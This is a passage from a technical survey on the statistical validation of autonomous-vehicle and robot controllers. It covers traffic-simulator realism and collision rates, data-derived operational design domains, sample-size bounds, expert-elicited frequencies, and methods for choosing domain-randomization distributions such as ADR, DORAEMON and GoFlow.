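The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge is a standard benchmark for these simulators. Each one receives a second of recorded traffic and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), the realism score depends on how likely the recorded future is, given the simulated ones. It compares speeds, distances between road users, and positions on the road. On the 2025 version, *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents*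 (2026) reports a score of 0.40 for cars that keep their velocity, 0.71 for its own model, and 0.83 for the recorded traffic itself. On the 2024 version, Liang obtained 0.65 for SUMO and 0.75 for SMART.

A good score can coexist with far too many crashes. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, counted collisions among all moving road users:

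| Source of traffic | Road users that collide | Scenes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 0.56% | 5.2% |
| SMART | 3.13% | 15.1% |
| CAT-K, a refined version of SMART | 3.41% | 15.7% |

A collision rate of 0.56% over a few seconds is far higher than that of real vehicles, so much of it must come from tracking errors. The learned simulators still produce collisions at nearly six times that rate.

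Wang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to objects the recording car's sensors missed. If a driver brakes for an obstacle hidden behind a lorry, the recording contains the braking but not the obstacle, and a network trained on many such cases learns to stop for no reason. The researchers therefore trained a second network to recognize movements that lead to collisions or traffic violations, and used it to make those movements less likely. With CAT-K, collisions fell from 3.41% to 2.46% of road users, but the realism score also fell, from about 0.76 to 0.72. They argue that the score rewards similarity to incomplete recordings. That may be true, but their correction moves the traffic towards rules they chose, so it doesn't establish how often real drivers behave badly.

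Errors can also accumulate over longer runs. When Liang extended the simulations to 60 seconds, TrafficBots, another learned simulator, had a collision rate of 25%, compared with 0.35% for SMART and 0.47% for SUMO. SMART's cars left the road almost three times as often as SUMO's, and in one example its left-turning cars failed to yield to oncoming traffic and collided with it. An engineer testing a vehicle in such traffic can't assume that rare dangerous manoeuvres occur at a realistic rate.

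### Deriving the domain itself from records

Sometimes nobody has written down the conditions in which a system works, as with some older systems. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, reconstruct the operational design domain from recorded conditions. They put a Gaussian bump α_i with a peak of 1 on each record and combine the bumps into a degree of membership:

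$$\alpha(x) = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

A condition x belongs to the domain if α(x) reaches a threshold. The researchers use held-back records to set the threshold so that a new record from the same source has at most, say, a 10% probability of falling outside the domain. The typical distance between neighbouring records determines the width of the bumps. If some conditions are known to be outside the domain, the algorithm narrows nearby bumps until α is low enough at those conditions.

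The method was tested on neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance, using 622,110 recorded states for vertical avoidance and 385,925 for horizontal avoidance. The true domains were known, so the result could be checked on a million test points for each system. More than 99% of the points the method accepted belonged to the domain. But with the 10% threshold, it accepted only 59% of the test points in the vertical domain and 46% of those in the horizontal domain, because the records contained no states from large parts of either domain.

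The new method was much better than a convex hull at leaving out a dangerous region in the middle of the data. The researchers removed all states in which two aircraft were within 300 feet vertically and at most eight seconds from their closest approach. The convex hull, the smallest convex shape around the remaining records, wrongly included 54.7% of test points from that region. The new method included 4.2%, or 0.55% when given examples of the removed states.

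The resulting region doesn't show how often each condition occurs. Christensen and colleagues place bumps similar to those of de Gelder and colleagues, but merge repeated records first, so a state that occurred a thousand times counts the same as one that occurred once. Engineers who want to sample from the region still need a distribution over it, and drawing uniformly would bring back the dependence on the choice of variable. Christensen and colleagues also caution that the domain includes any unsafe conditions in the data and omits valid conditions that nobody recorded.

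### What n records can't rule out

If n independent records contain no example of some condition, such as a car driving on the wrong side of the road, its true probability is at most about 3/n at 95% confidence. The calculation is the same as for a vehicle that passes every test. A kind of braking absent from all 1,150 recorded cases could still make up as much as 0.26% of braking, and a kind of cut-in absent from 289 could make up as much as 1.03% of cut-ins. These limits assume independent records, but all the drivers in that dataset followed one route, so for anything that depends on the route, n is closer to 1.

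The number of records limits what simulated tests can show, however many are run. Suppose engineers fit a density to 1,000 records and draw 30,000 conditions from it. The vehicle passes every test, and they certify a violation probability of at most 0.01% at 95% confidence. This bound is correct for the fitted density, but on the road, a condition missing from the records may have a probability of up to 0.3%, thirty times the certified bound, and the vehicle may fail in it every time.

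Even if the density is right about everything else, a bound for the road has to add the two contributions. With the 5% chance of error split equally between records and tests, the 3 in 3/n becomes 3.69, and the bound is

$$\frac{3.69}{1{,}000}+\frac{3.69}{30{,}000} \approx 0.369\% + 0.012\% = 0.381\%$$

With three million simulated tests, the total would still be 0.369%. Bringing the first term down to 0.01% would take about 37,000 records.

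The 3/n limit applies to a single condition specified before anyone looks at the records. The combined probability of all the conditions missing from the records can be much higher. If 100 rare kinds of event each have a probability of 0.1%, a set of 1,000 records misses each kind with a probability of 37%, so the missing kinds have a combined probability of 3.7% on average. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method for estimating this total, which he credited to Alan Turing. The estimate is the number of kinds that appear exactly once, divided by n. If 37 kinds of event appear exactly once in 1,000 records, the estimate is 3.7%.

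Engineers don't need to count the kinds of failure if they group all the conditions in which the finished vehicle fails into one. If the vehicle passes on 1,000 new records not used in its design, its violation probability on the road is at most 0.3% at 95% confidence, however many kinds of failure there are. This bound requires the simulator to reproduce each record faithfully, including how other road users would react. With n records, engineers can certify an ε below 3/n for the road only by also relying on something else, usually an assumption about the shape of the density where there are no records.

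### What expert judgement can add

Experts can name conditions that the records lack, such as black ice on a bridge that opened last summer, and give a range for how often each occurs. Rough ranges are often enough to identify which conditions affect the bound most, and so where to collect data. The EPA warns that distributions based mainly on judgement can be considerably biased, and that readers may mistake them for measurements unless the analyst documents where they came from.

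It helps to ask experts for counts, such as how many winter mornings in a thousand have black ice. People tend to give ranges that are too narrow, so a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke tests experts on questions whose answers the analyst already knows. The method gives more weight to experts whose ranges contain the right answers about as often as they should.

The analyst should carry the range through to the bound instead of replacing it with its midpoint. Suppose an expert puts black ice at 0.05% to 0.5% of drives. The vehicle passes 17 tests on black ice and 3,688 elsewhere, which bounds its violation probability at 20% on ice and 0.1% elsewhere, with 95% confidence in both bounds together. If q is the frequency of black ice, the overall bound is

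$$V \le 20\%\cdot q + 0.1\%\cdot(1-q)$$

This gives 0.11% at the low end of the expert's range, 0.15% at the midpoint and 0.20% at the high end. If the requirement were 0.18%, using the midpoint would hide that the vehicle might not meet it. The engineers should report 0.20% at 95% confidence, provided that black ice occurs on at most 0.5% of drives. The 95% doesn't cover the chance that the expert is wrong.

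When several frequencies are uncertain, the analyst looks for the combination that gives the highest overall bound. This is easy to calculate because the overall bound is a weighted sum. The analyst sets every frequency to the bottom of its range, then raises each in turn as far as its range allows, starting with the condition that has the highest failure bound, until the frequencies add up to 100%.

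## How domain randomization trains on a chosen distribution

Engineers also draw operating conditions at random to train a controller. In domain randomization, they train a policy in a simulator and redraw the simulator's parameters at random, usually for every episode (one simulated run). They choose the distribution for these draws to produce a good policy, so it need not match how often conditions occur on the road.

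Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) introduced the name in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, though they credit others with training robot controllers on varied friction and delays. Their neural networks located an object on a table from a single camera image. For each simulated training image, they redrew the textures, the lights, the camera's position and the number of other objects in view. Many surfaces had checker patterns or color gradients that hardly any real table has. They hypothesized that, with enough variety in the simulator, the real world would be just one more variation for the network. In 480 photographs of a real table, the networks were off by about 1.5 cm on average. On simulated images the error was only 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so results from the training distribution would have overstated real accuracy.

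### The training loop

Write ξ for the simulator parameters that the analyst randomizes, such as friction, load and sensor delay, and p(ξ) for their distribution in training. These parameters are the part of the operating condition δ that the simulator redraws. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw ξ from p(ξ) and set the simulator accordingly.
2. Run the current policy for one episode and add up its rewards. The total is called the return.
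3. Adjust the policy slightly in the direction that should raise the return.
4. Discard ξ and draw again.

In practice, the computer runs many episodes in parallel, each with its own ξ, and makes one adjustment based on their average. If J(π, ξ) is the expected return of policy π in a simulator with parameters ξ, the loop tries to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big]$$

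A batch of fresh draws gives an unbiased estimate of the direction in which this average rises fastest, so over many adjustments the policy is fitted to the whole distribution rather than to one particular sample. Unlike adversarial training, domain randomization does not search for hard conditions.

Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026) point out in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* that the scenario approach, unlike domain randomization, fixes its draws at the outset. The design must then meet the requirement in every sampled condition, whereas domain randomization allows failures in some episodes if the returns in others make up for them.

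Even with a fixed set of samples, the scenario guarantee wouldn't be useful, because its bounds are small only when a few of the samples determine the solution. A policy chosen for its average performance depends on every sample, since removing any one usually shifts the best policy a little. Garatti and Campi's bound for non-convex problems then allows a violation probability of up to 100%.

### Why a high return is not a guarantee

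Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026) write in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* that domain randomization generally lacks theoretical guarantees. One reason is that the average return only loosely limits how often a policy fails. Suppose a delivery van earns 10 points for a quick trip, 9 for a slow one and −100 for a crash. A policy that always drives quickly and crashes in 0.5% of conditions averages 9.45 points. One that always drives slowly and never crashes averages 9, so training favors the policy that crashes.

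A crash penalty above 190 points would reverse the order, so the crash rate depends on a number the engineers put into the reward. A policy that averages exactly 9 points could have a crash rate anywhere from zero to about 0.9%.

The engineers don't know the final policy's average either. Each batch of fresh draws is a fair test of the version of the policy that ran in it. The next adjustment replaces that version, so a million training episodes without a crash don't count as a million tests of the policy that will go into the van.

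### Testing the frozen policy on a stated distribution

To get a guarantee, the engineers freeze the trained policy and test it like any other finished controller, on new conditions drawn from a stated distribution P. As before, if all 299 tests pass, the violation probability under P is at most 1%, with 95% confidence. The engineers can also allow for a failure or two by planning more tests. If they decide in advance to run 473, for example, the same bound holds with at most one failure.

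The training distribution p(ξ) doesn't appear in this calculation, so engineers can choose p(ξ) and P for different purposes. If 1% of real roads are icy, training at the real frequencies would use 99% of the episodes on dry and wet roads, where there may be little left to learn. The engineers might instead train on dry, wet and icy roads in equal shares, then test on the real mix of 90%, 9% and 1% so that the bound applies to that mix. If they also drew the test conditions from p(ξ), the bound would apply to a mix in which a third of the roads are icy.

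A frozen policy's weights no longer change, but a policy with memory can still adapt during a run, for instance by braking lightly and recording how much the van slows down. The tests have to handle this memory the way the van will in use. If the van keeps its memory between trips, tests that reset it before every run would measure a different controller.

Choosing among several trained policies can also invalidate the bound. Suppose training produces 20 policies, each with a violation probability just above 1%, and the engineers run 299 separate tests on each. Each policy has about a 5% chance of passing all its tests, so the chance that at least one does is 64%. The engineers can avoid this by choosing a policy on one batch of conditions and certifying it on another. They could also test every policy 597 times, which lowers each one's chance of passing to about 0.25% and keeps the chance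 that any of the 20 passes below 5%.

### Three meanings of "covering" a design domain

Supporters of wide randomization often say that it covers the conditions a system will meet. For example, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) write in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* that after careful calibration the randomized simulators can "cover the real-world variability". Whether training has then dealt with the operational design domain (ODD), as a safety engineer might assume, depends on what "cover" means.

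The weakest meaning is that the real condition lies in the support of p(ξ), the set of conditions that training could draw. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes the aim of domain randomization this way. But when many parameters are drawn at random, the draws are as unlikely to come near the real combination as to hit the worst case, so training may never come close to the real one. If the policy still works there, it does so only by generalizing from quite different conditions. The support also leaves out anything the simulator has no parameter for. Tobin and colleagues mention wear and play in the gears as effects that simulators of the time didn't capture.

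A stronger claim is that the draws include every class of condition in the ODD, which is what coverage means in combinatorial testing. Long training runs easily achieve this for individual classes: one with a probability of one in 10,000 appears about 100 times in a million episodes. But this doesn't show that the policy learned to handle that class, because failing in all 100 episodes would barely change the average over all episodes.

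The strongest meaning is representativeness, where conditions appear as often as they do in deployment. Only this gives a field failure rate. Take the vehicle from the first section, which fails in 0.1% of wet conditions and 40% of icy ones, and test it for a very long time under three distributions:

| Test distribution | Dry | Wet | Icy | Share of tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost all dry | 99% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.04% |
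| Field frequencies | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.41% |
| Mostly icy | 5% | 5% | 90% | 36% |

All three distributions have the same support, and each campaign includes every class, so the results differ only because the frequencies do. The frequencies within each class also have to be right, because the 40% depends on the mix of slopes and speeds among icy conditions.

Coverage has no meaning in Garatti and Campi's theory, so a scenario guarantee doesn't show that every class appeared in the tests. Engineers have to check that separately. If they want a field failure rate, they need evidence that P matches the deployment distribution, or a bound on the density ratio between the two.

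### How far the randomized policy falls short of the best one

Chen and colleagues study the gap between the best return that any policy could achieve in the real system and the return that the policy trained in simulation achieves there. They model the simulator as M candidate systems, one of which behaves exactly like the real one, though nobody knows which. The policy can use its whole history of observations, and the theory assumes that training finds the policy with the highest average return over candidates drawn uniformly.

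The proof starts with an argument about averages. Suppose some policy loses at most C points, compared with the best possible, in each of the M candidates. The randomized policy has the highest average return, so its losses over all M candidates add up to at most MC. No loss can be negative, so its loss in the real system is also at most MC.

It remains to find a policy with a small C. When the candidates are clearly different, Chen and colleagues construct one that tries actions on which they disagree, works out which candidate it is facing, and then acts optimally. For a run of T steps, the gap then grows only like a power of log T. When some candidates are nearly identical, the policy may never tell them apart, but the gap is still at most of the order

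$$D\sqrt{M^{3}\,T\,\log(MT)}$$

Here D limits the average number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. This bound on the gap grows more slowly than T, the largest possible gap, so the loss per step shrinks as runs get longer. Chen and colleagues also prove that for any policy, some set of candidates produces a gap of the order √(DMT).

The result holds whichever candidate is the real system, so it would also hold if the vehicle met different candidates on different days, however often it met each one. But like any limit on regret, it doesn't limit the number of failures.

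The condition on D is a serious limitation for safety because a wrecked van can't return to its state before the crash, so no finite D exists for a system with irreversible crashes. Chen and colleagues show that without this condition, the gap can grow in proportion to T. The runs may also have to be extremely long. With 100 candidates, D = 10, and the formula's unknown constant taken as 1, the bound drops below the trivial limit T only after about 2.6 billion steps, which is more than eight years of driving at ten decisions per second.

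For parameters that vary continuously, such as friction, the uniform draw never picks exactly the real system. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the policy's return changes smoothly near the real system, and divide the main term of the bound by the probability of drawing a nearby one. Widening the randomization lowers that probability. If an analyst doubles the ranges of five parameters as a precaution, the probability falls by a factor of 32 and the main term becomes at least 32 times larger. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) attributes the bound's rapid growth with the number of candidates partly to uniform randomization ignoring any data from the real system. Engineers can use such data to tune p(ξ).

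### Why the policy needs memory

A policy without memory can't work out which system it is facing, so it has to use the same response in all of them. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give a small example in which no such response works. The state x follows

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + u_t, \qquad a = 1.1 \text{ or } a = -1.1$$

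where u is the control input. With no control, x grows by 10% at every step. A memoryless linear controller sets u_t = kx_t, which turns the factor a into a + k. The state dies out only if a + k lies between −1 and 1. For a = 1.1 this requires k to be between −2.1 and −0.1, and for a = −1.1 it requires k to be between 0.1 and 2.1, so no k works for both.

The rule u_t = −0.21x_{t−1}, which uses one step of memory, stabilizes both systems because the previous state carries information about the sign of a. If a is positive, x tends to keep its sign from one step to the next, and if a is negative, x tends to alternate in sign. In both cases the input counteracts the growth of x.

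If the sign of the input's effect is unknown, as in x_{t+1} = x_t + bu_t with b equal to 1.1 or −1.1, no linear controller stabilizes both systems, however much memory it has. A nonlinear controller could apply a small input, measure which way the state moves and adjust its next input accordingly. In a less artificial test, Fujinami and colleagues trained one linear controller for ten simulated pendulums, with masses and lengths drawn between 0.5 and 5. The cost fell substantially only once the controller used the last five states.

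### Linear systems with an unknown model

*Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) states that all known bounds on the gap between simulation and reality require at least a finite set of actions. Steering and braking are continuous, so this would exclude most vehicles and robots. There is an exception for the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard problem in which

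$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t$$

where w is random noise and the cost is quadratic in the state x and the input u. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, study this problem when the matrices A and B are unknown. An engineer runs N experiments on the real system, estimates A and B, and puts an ellipsoid around the estimate that contains the true values with high confidence. Three ways of designing the controller are then available:

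- Certainty equivalence treats the estimate as exact.
- Robust control minimizes the largest loss, relative to the best controller, over the whole ellipsoid.
- Domain randomization minimizes the average cost over systems drawn uniformly from the ellipsoid.

With enough experiments, the extra cost of the randomized controller falls as tr(SF⁻¹)/N, up to a constant factor. F is the Fisher information in one experiment, and S measures how much errors in the parameters raise the cost. No method can achieve a faster rate, and certainty equivalence matches it. For robust control, the corresponding term is the number of unknown parameters times the norm of SF⁻¹, divided by N. If only one of ten unknown parameters affects the cost, that term can be ten times as large. Both are upper bounds, so they don't prove that robust control improves more slowly, although it did in the experiments.

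This result depends on shrinking the randomization distribution along with the ellipsoid as data come in. If an analyst kept the original wide ranges, the average would still include systems that the data had ruled out, and the extra cost might never fall to zero.

Robust control does better than certainty equivalence when data are scarce. Suppose control effort is heavily penalized, the true system has a = 1.05, and the estimate is 1.01. Certainty equivalence then gives k = −0.0424, so the state grows by a factor of 1.0076 at each step. Robust control over a set that includes the true value stabilizes the system. Fujinami and colleagues prove that robust control can need much less data than certainty equivalence before its bound applies. In their simulations, domain randomization also stabilized the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence, but they could not prove this advantage.

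Averaging is safer in this problem than in the delivery van example, where the crash penalty was finite and good trips could make up for crashes. An unstable system has infinite cost, so a controller that fails to stabilize even a small share of the distribution has an infinite average cost.

The proof assumes that the real system is linear and differs from the model only in the values of A and B. Fujinami and colleagues note that people often credit domain randomization with handling other simulator errors too, but their paper leaves that case open.

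### Whether training finds the best average

The results so far assume that the policy with the best average is already known. For the LQR problem, the average cost is not a convex function of the controller, so a gradient method might stop at a poor solution. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization*, proved that policy gradient reaches the best average over a fixed sample of systems if the systems are similar enough. Nguyen-Le and Matni extended the proof to the training loop engineers use, which draws new systems at every step. If training starts from a controller that stabilizes every system and uses large enough batches, then with high probability the final controller's average cost over the whole distribution is within a chosen margin of the lowest possible.

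Nguyen-Le and Matni call their similarity condition "very restrictive". If the best achievable cost is 3, on a scale where no system's cost can be below 1, the entries of A and B can differ between systems by at most about 0.00000003. Analysts use domain randomization because systems differ by far more than that.

Their experiment, which went well beyond the theorem, trained a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart, with pole lengths drawn uniformly between 0.2 and 0.8 metres. They compared drawing eight new systems at each step with using eight systems fixed at the start, and repeated the training 1,000 times. Drawing new systems gave a lower average cost and controllers that varied less between repetitions, but training took 40.5 seconds, compared with 33.1 for the fixed systems. The advantage should shrink as the fixed sample grows, because a larger sample represents the distribution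 better.

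## Methods for setting the randomization distribution

Domain randomization needs a training distribution p(ξ) over simulator parameters such as friction and mass. Engineers usually pick a range for each parameter, train a policy, try it on the robot and adjust the ranges. Some automated methods fit the distribution to measurements from the real system, and others change it during training according to how well the policy performs.

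### How much hand-set ranges matter

Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, measured how much the choice matters. They trained policies for two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker, in one physics simulator and then ran them in a second one, which stood in for the real world. They randomized the masses, the damping and gravity, 9 parameters for Hopper and 15 for Walker, with a separate bell curve for each. Writing φ for the means and variances of these curves, they looked for

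$$\max_{\phi}\; J_{\text{real}}(\pi_\phi), \qquad \pi_\phi = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_\phi}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big]$$

The right-hand problem is ordinary training, and the left-hand problem is to find the distribution whose trained policy scores best in the target system. The search improved the score over that of the starting distribution by an average of 102% for Hopper and 80% for Walker. The smallest improvements in five repetitions were 28% and 19%, respectively.

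The starting distribution was crude, with a variance of 1 for every parameter whatever its unit, so the search might have gained less had it started from an experienced engineer's ranges. The search also takes a lot of work on a real robot, because each distribution it considers needs a full training run and a real trial. The winning distribution is chosen only because policies trained on it do well, so it is not an estimate of the real masses or damping.

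### Too narrow and too wide

If the distribution is too narrow, the real system lies outside it and the policy may fail there. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), for example, OpenAI researchers trained a neural network on simulated images to estimate a cube's orientation in a robot's hand. Without randomization, the network's average error was 4.0° in simulation and 128.8° on the real cube. With randomization, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°.

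A wide distribution can make the policy too cautious. Suppose a van can't sense friction and must always be able to stop within the same distance. Its highest safe speed is then proportional to the square root of the lowest friction coefficient in the range. Lowering that minimum from 0.4 to 0.1 halves the van's safe speed on every road, including dry ones. A policy with memory loses less speed because it can adapt to the road during the run.

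With an even wider distribution, training can fail altogether, because so many episodes are impossible to complete that the policy rarely receives a reward it can learn from. In *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023) trained a robot arm to push a box with an unknown center of mass to within 3 cm of a target. Policies trained with 17 parameters randomized uniformly over their full ranges succeeded in 0.02% of simulated trials and in none of 30 real ones. Policies trained without randomization succeeded in 15% of simulated trials and 4 of 30 real ones.

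### Fitting the distribution to the real system

Measurements from the real system can show which parameter values are plausible. SimOpt, the method in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018), alternates between simulator and robot:

1. Train a policy on the current distribution.
2. Run it on the real robot and record the trajectory.
3. Run the same policy in simulators drawn from the distribution, and score how far each simulated trajectory is from the real one.
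4. Shift the distribution towards parameters with small discrepancies, and start again.

Step 4 limits how much the new distribution can differ from the old one, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The current policy was trained on the old distribution, so its behavior in very different simulators might not be informative.

Other methods fit the distribution to trajectories recorded beforehand. *Online vs. Offline Adaptive Domain Randomization Benchmark* (2022) points out that these can come from human demonstrations or from policies for similar tasks. However, the fit can then use only the information in those recordings.

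Engineers can use recordings by applying Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each parameter value by the probability of the data given that value. Suppose a van brakes hard from 15 m/s. The simulator predicts a speed of 15 − 9.8μ m/s after one second, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.5 m/s. An engineer considers three values of μ equally likely, then measures speeds of 9.1 m/s and 9.3 m/s in two tests.

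| Friction μ | Predicted speed | Before the tests | After the first test | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.10 m/s | 33.3% | 10.5% | 3.8% |
| 0.6 | 9.12 m/s | 33.3% | 77.3% | 95.1% |
| 0.7 | 8.14 m/s | 33.3% | 12.2% | 1.1% |

The first measurement is two standard deviations (1.0 m/s) below the prediction for μ = 0.5, which gives a relative likelihood of e⁻² = 0.135. The other two values of μ have relative likelihoods of 0.999 and 0.158. Dividing each likelihood by the sum of all three gives the fourth column, which is then the prior for the same calculation with the second test. Training would then draw μ from the distribution in the last column.

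A complicated simulator usually has no formula for the probability of a trajectory. *BayesSim* (Ramos, Possas and Fox, 2019) works without one. The method runs the simulator with many parameter values and uses the results to train a model that predicts a distribution over parameters from a trajectory. Given a trajectory from the real robot, the model then produces a posterior over the simulator's parameters. Ramos et al. report that randomizing with this posterior worked better than randomizing with uniform priors.

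DROPO, by Gabriele Tiboni, Karol Arndt and Ville Kyrki, instead fits the mean and covariance of a bell curve p_φ by maximum likelihood. Each recorded transition consists of a state s, an action a and the next state s′, and the method solves

$$\max_{\phi} \sum_{(s,a,s')} \log \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_\phi}\big[P_\xi(s' \mid s,a)\big]$$

where P_ξ is the probability that a simulator with parameters ξ gives to the transition. In *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell study what happens to this fit as the recordings grow. They assume that one fixed parameter vector ξ* generated all the data, and that only a distribution concentrated entirely at ξ* can reproduce them. Under some further regularity conditions, the fitted mean then converges to ξ* and the fitted covariance to zero.

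This suits a robot whose mass never changes, but the sampling distribution P in a guarantee also has to describe how conditions vary. Ten thousand transitions from one afternoon would give a distribution concentrated at that afternoon's friction. Data from many days could keep the variation in the fit, because the formula averages over ξ separately for each transition. Suppose the van makes one braking test a day, and the measured speeds have a standard deviation of 1.1 m/s. If the simulator's own error has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, the fitted standard deviation σ of friction satisfies (9.8σ)² + 0.5² = 1.1², so σ = 0.1. But the same spread would appear if friction never changed and the simulator understated the measurement error. The difference hardly matters for training, but an engineer would have to find out which explanation is right before using the fit as P.

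The recordings may also be uninformative about the parameter that matters. If the van only braked gently, the tyres would have held at any friction above 0.3, so the data can't distinguish 0.4 from 0.9. Fickinger and colleagues prove that the fit then approaches a set of distributions that explain the data equally well, but they can't determine the size of this set without further assumptions.

### Widening the distribution as the policy improves

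OpenAI's researchers developed automatic domain randomization (ADR), which uses real measurements only to choose the starting point. Policy training starts with one simulator calibrated to the robot. ADR then gives each parameter i a uniform distribution between a lower limit L_i and an upper limit H_i, and moves these limits during training.

From time to time it fixes one parameter at one of its limits, draws the others as usual, and records how many times the policy succeeds in the episode. Once it has enough such episodes for, say, the upper limit, it computes their average p̄ and applies

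$$H_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} H_i + \Delta & \text{if } \bar p \ge t_H \\ H_i - \Delta & \text{if } \bar p \le t_L \\ H_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where t_L and t_H are performance thresholds and Δ is a fixed step. The lower limit moves in the opposite directions. The researchers hoped that with enough variety, a network with memory couldn't memorize a solution for each simulator and would have to learn to adapt during the run.

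The policies were compared on turning a block in a robot hand, with 500 simulated trials and 10 real ones for each policy. A trial ends after 50 successes in a row.

| Training distribution | Mean successes in simulation | Mean successes on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| ADR, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| ADR, longer training with more computers | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The ranges in the last row were, by geometric mean, about 2.1 times as wide as the widest ranges the hand-set policy could handle. The robot scores are rough because each comes from only ten real trials, but their ordering is clear.

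The simulated trials all used the hand-set distribution, on which no ADR policy had trained. In these trials, the policy trained on the hand-set distribution did slightly better than the ADR policy with the same training time, but it did much worse on the robot. The researchers explain that the robot hand and the simulator had changed since they tuned the distribution's ranges.

Engineers using ADR still decide which parameters the simulator varies, what counts as a success, and how large each step is. OpenAI's claim that ADR removes the need for domain knowledge therefore seems too strong.

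Tiboni and colleagues turn the same idea into a constrained optimization, which they call DORAEMON. It makes the distribution as spread out as possible, as measured by its entropy H, while the policy still succeeds often enough:

$$\max_{p_{\text{new}}} \; H(p_{\text{new}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(\text{success} \mid p_{\text{new}}) \ge \alpha, \quad \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, p_{\text{old}}) \le \epsilon$$

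The second constraint prevents sudden jumps. To check the first without extra runs, the algorithm reuses the K episodes it has just trained on and weights each success by how much more likely its parameters are under the new distribution:

$$\Pr(\text{success} \mid p_{\text{new}}) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{p_{\text{new}}(\xi_k)}{p_{\text{old}}(\xi_k)}\, s_k$$

where s_k is 1 if episode k succeeded and 0 otherwise. This estimate can be too high, so if the success rate has fallen below α, the algorithm first looks for a nearby distribution with a higher one.

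In a toy problem, a cart has to hold its position on a slope of unknown angle, and beyond a certain angle its motor is too weak. The distribution widens past that angle until a share 1−α of the episodes fail, so the final success rate is α by design. Tiboni and colleagues set α to 0.5 in their other experiments because a lower success rate during training exposed the policy to more variety.

On the box-pushing task, DORAEMON succeeded in 66.6% of simulated trials over the full ranges and in 18 of 30 real trials. The DORAEMON paper's version of ADR succeeded in 30.5% of the simulated trials and 8 of 30 real ones.

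### Favoring conditions the policy can solve

Another family of methods starts with a wide distribution and shifts weight towards conditions in which the policy scores well. Mozifian, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies*, deliberately chose initial ranges that included unsolvable conditions. Write p₀ for the wide distribution, J(ξ) for the policy's score and c for a constant. The learned distribution p maximizes

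$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_0}\big[J(\xi)\log p(\xi)\big] - c\,\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p)$$

The second term stops p from collapsing onto a few easy conditions. If the scores aren't negative and p can take any shape, the solution for a fixed policy is

$$p(\xi) \propto p_0(\xi)\,\big(J(\xi)+c\big)$$

For example, suppose two conditions each make up half of p₀, and c = 0.25. A condition with a score of 1 would then get five times the weight of one with a score of 0, so the hard condition, which scores 0, would fall from 50% to 16.7%.

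The table gives some of the ranges for two simulated running robots, before and after training.

| Robot and parameter | Initial range | Learned range |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, torso size | −0.1 to 0.2 | 0.0015 to 0.09 |
| Hopper, friction | −3 to 10 | −3 to 3 |
| Half-Cheetah, torso size | −0.1 to 2.0 | 0.055 to 0.52 |
| Half-Cheetah, friction | −3 to 10 | 0.65 to 4.39 |

Removing negative torso sizes is clearly an improvement. But the method uses only the score, so it can't distinguish an impossible condition from a hard one, and it kept negative friction for Hopper. When Mozifian and colleagues trained Hopper on the worst tenth of the runs, as in EPOpt, the learned range for torso size extended to about 0.14 instead of 0.09. The range therefore depends on the training algorithm as well as the robot. With this version, Hopper also reached a high score in about half as many training rounds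 as with a fixed uniform distribution. All these tests were in simulation.

Bell curves and independent ranges can't describe a solvable region with an irregular shape, such as "heavy loads only on good roads". Curtis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills*, therefore use a normalizing flow, a neural network that turns simple random numbers into draws from a complicated distribution through a series of invertible steps. Because the steps are invertible, the change-of-variables formula gives the density of every draw. Their method, GoFlow, solves

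$$\max_{p,\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big] + \lambda H(p) - \kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{old}} \,\|\, p)$$

where λ rewards spread and κ slows down changes. For a fixed policy, and without the last term, the solution is p(ξ) ∝ exp(J/λ), so a condition whose return is 2.3λ lower gets a tenth of the density.

GoFlow was tested on six simulated tasks with intentionally large ranges, such as a body mass of 0 to 200 kg for a four-legged robot. Coverage here means the share of uniformly drawn conditions in which the policy's return exceeds a threshold. The table also gives the average return over the worst tenth of conditions.

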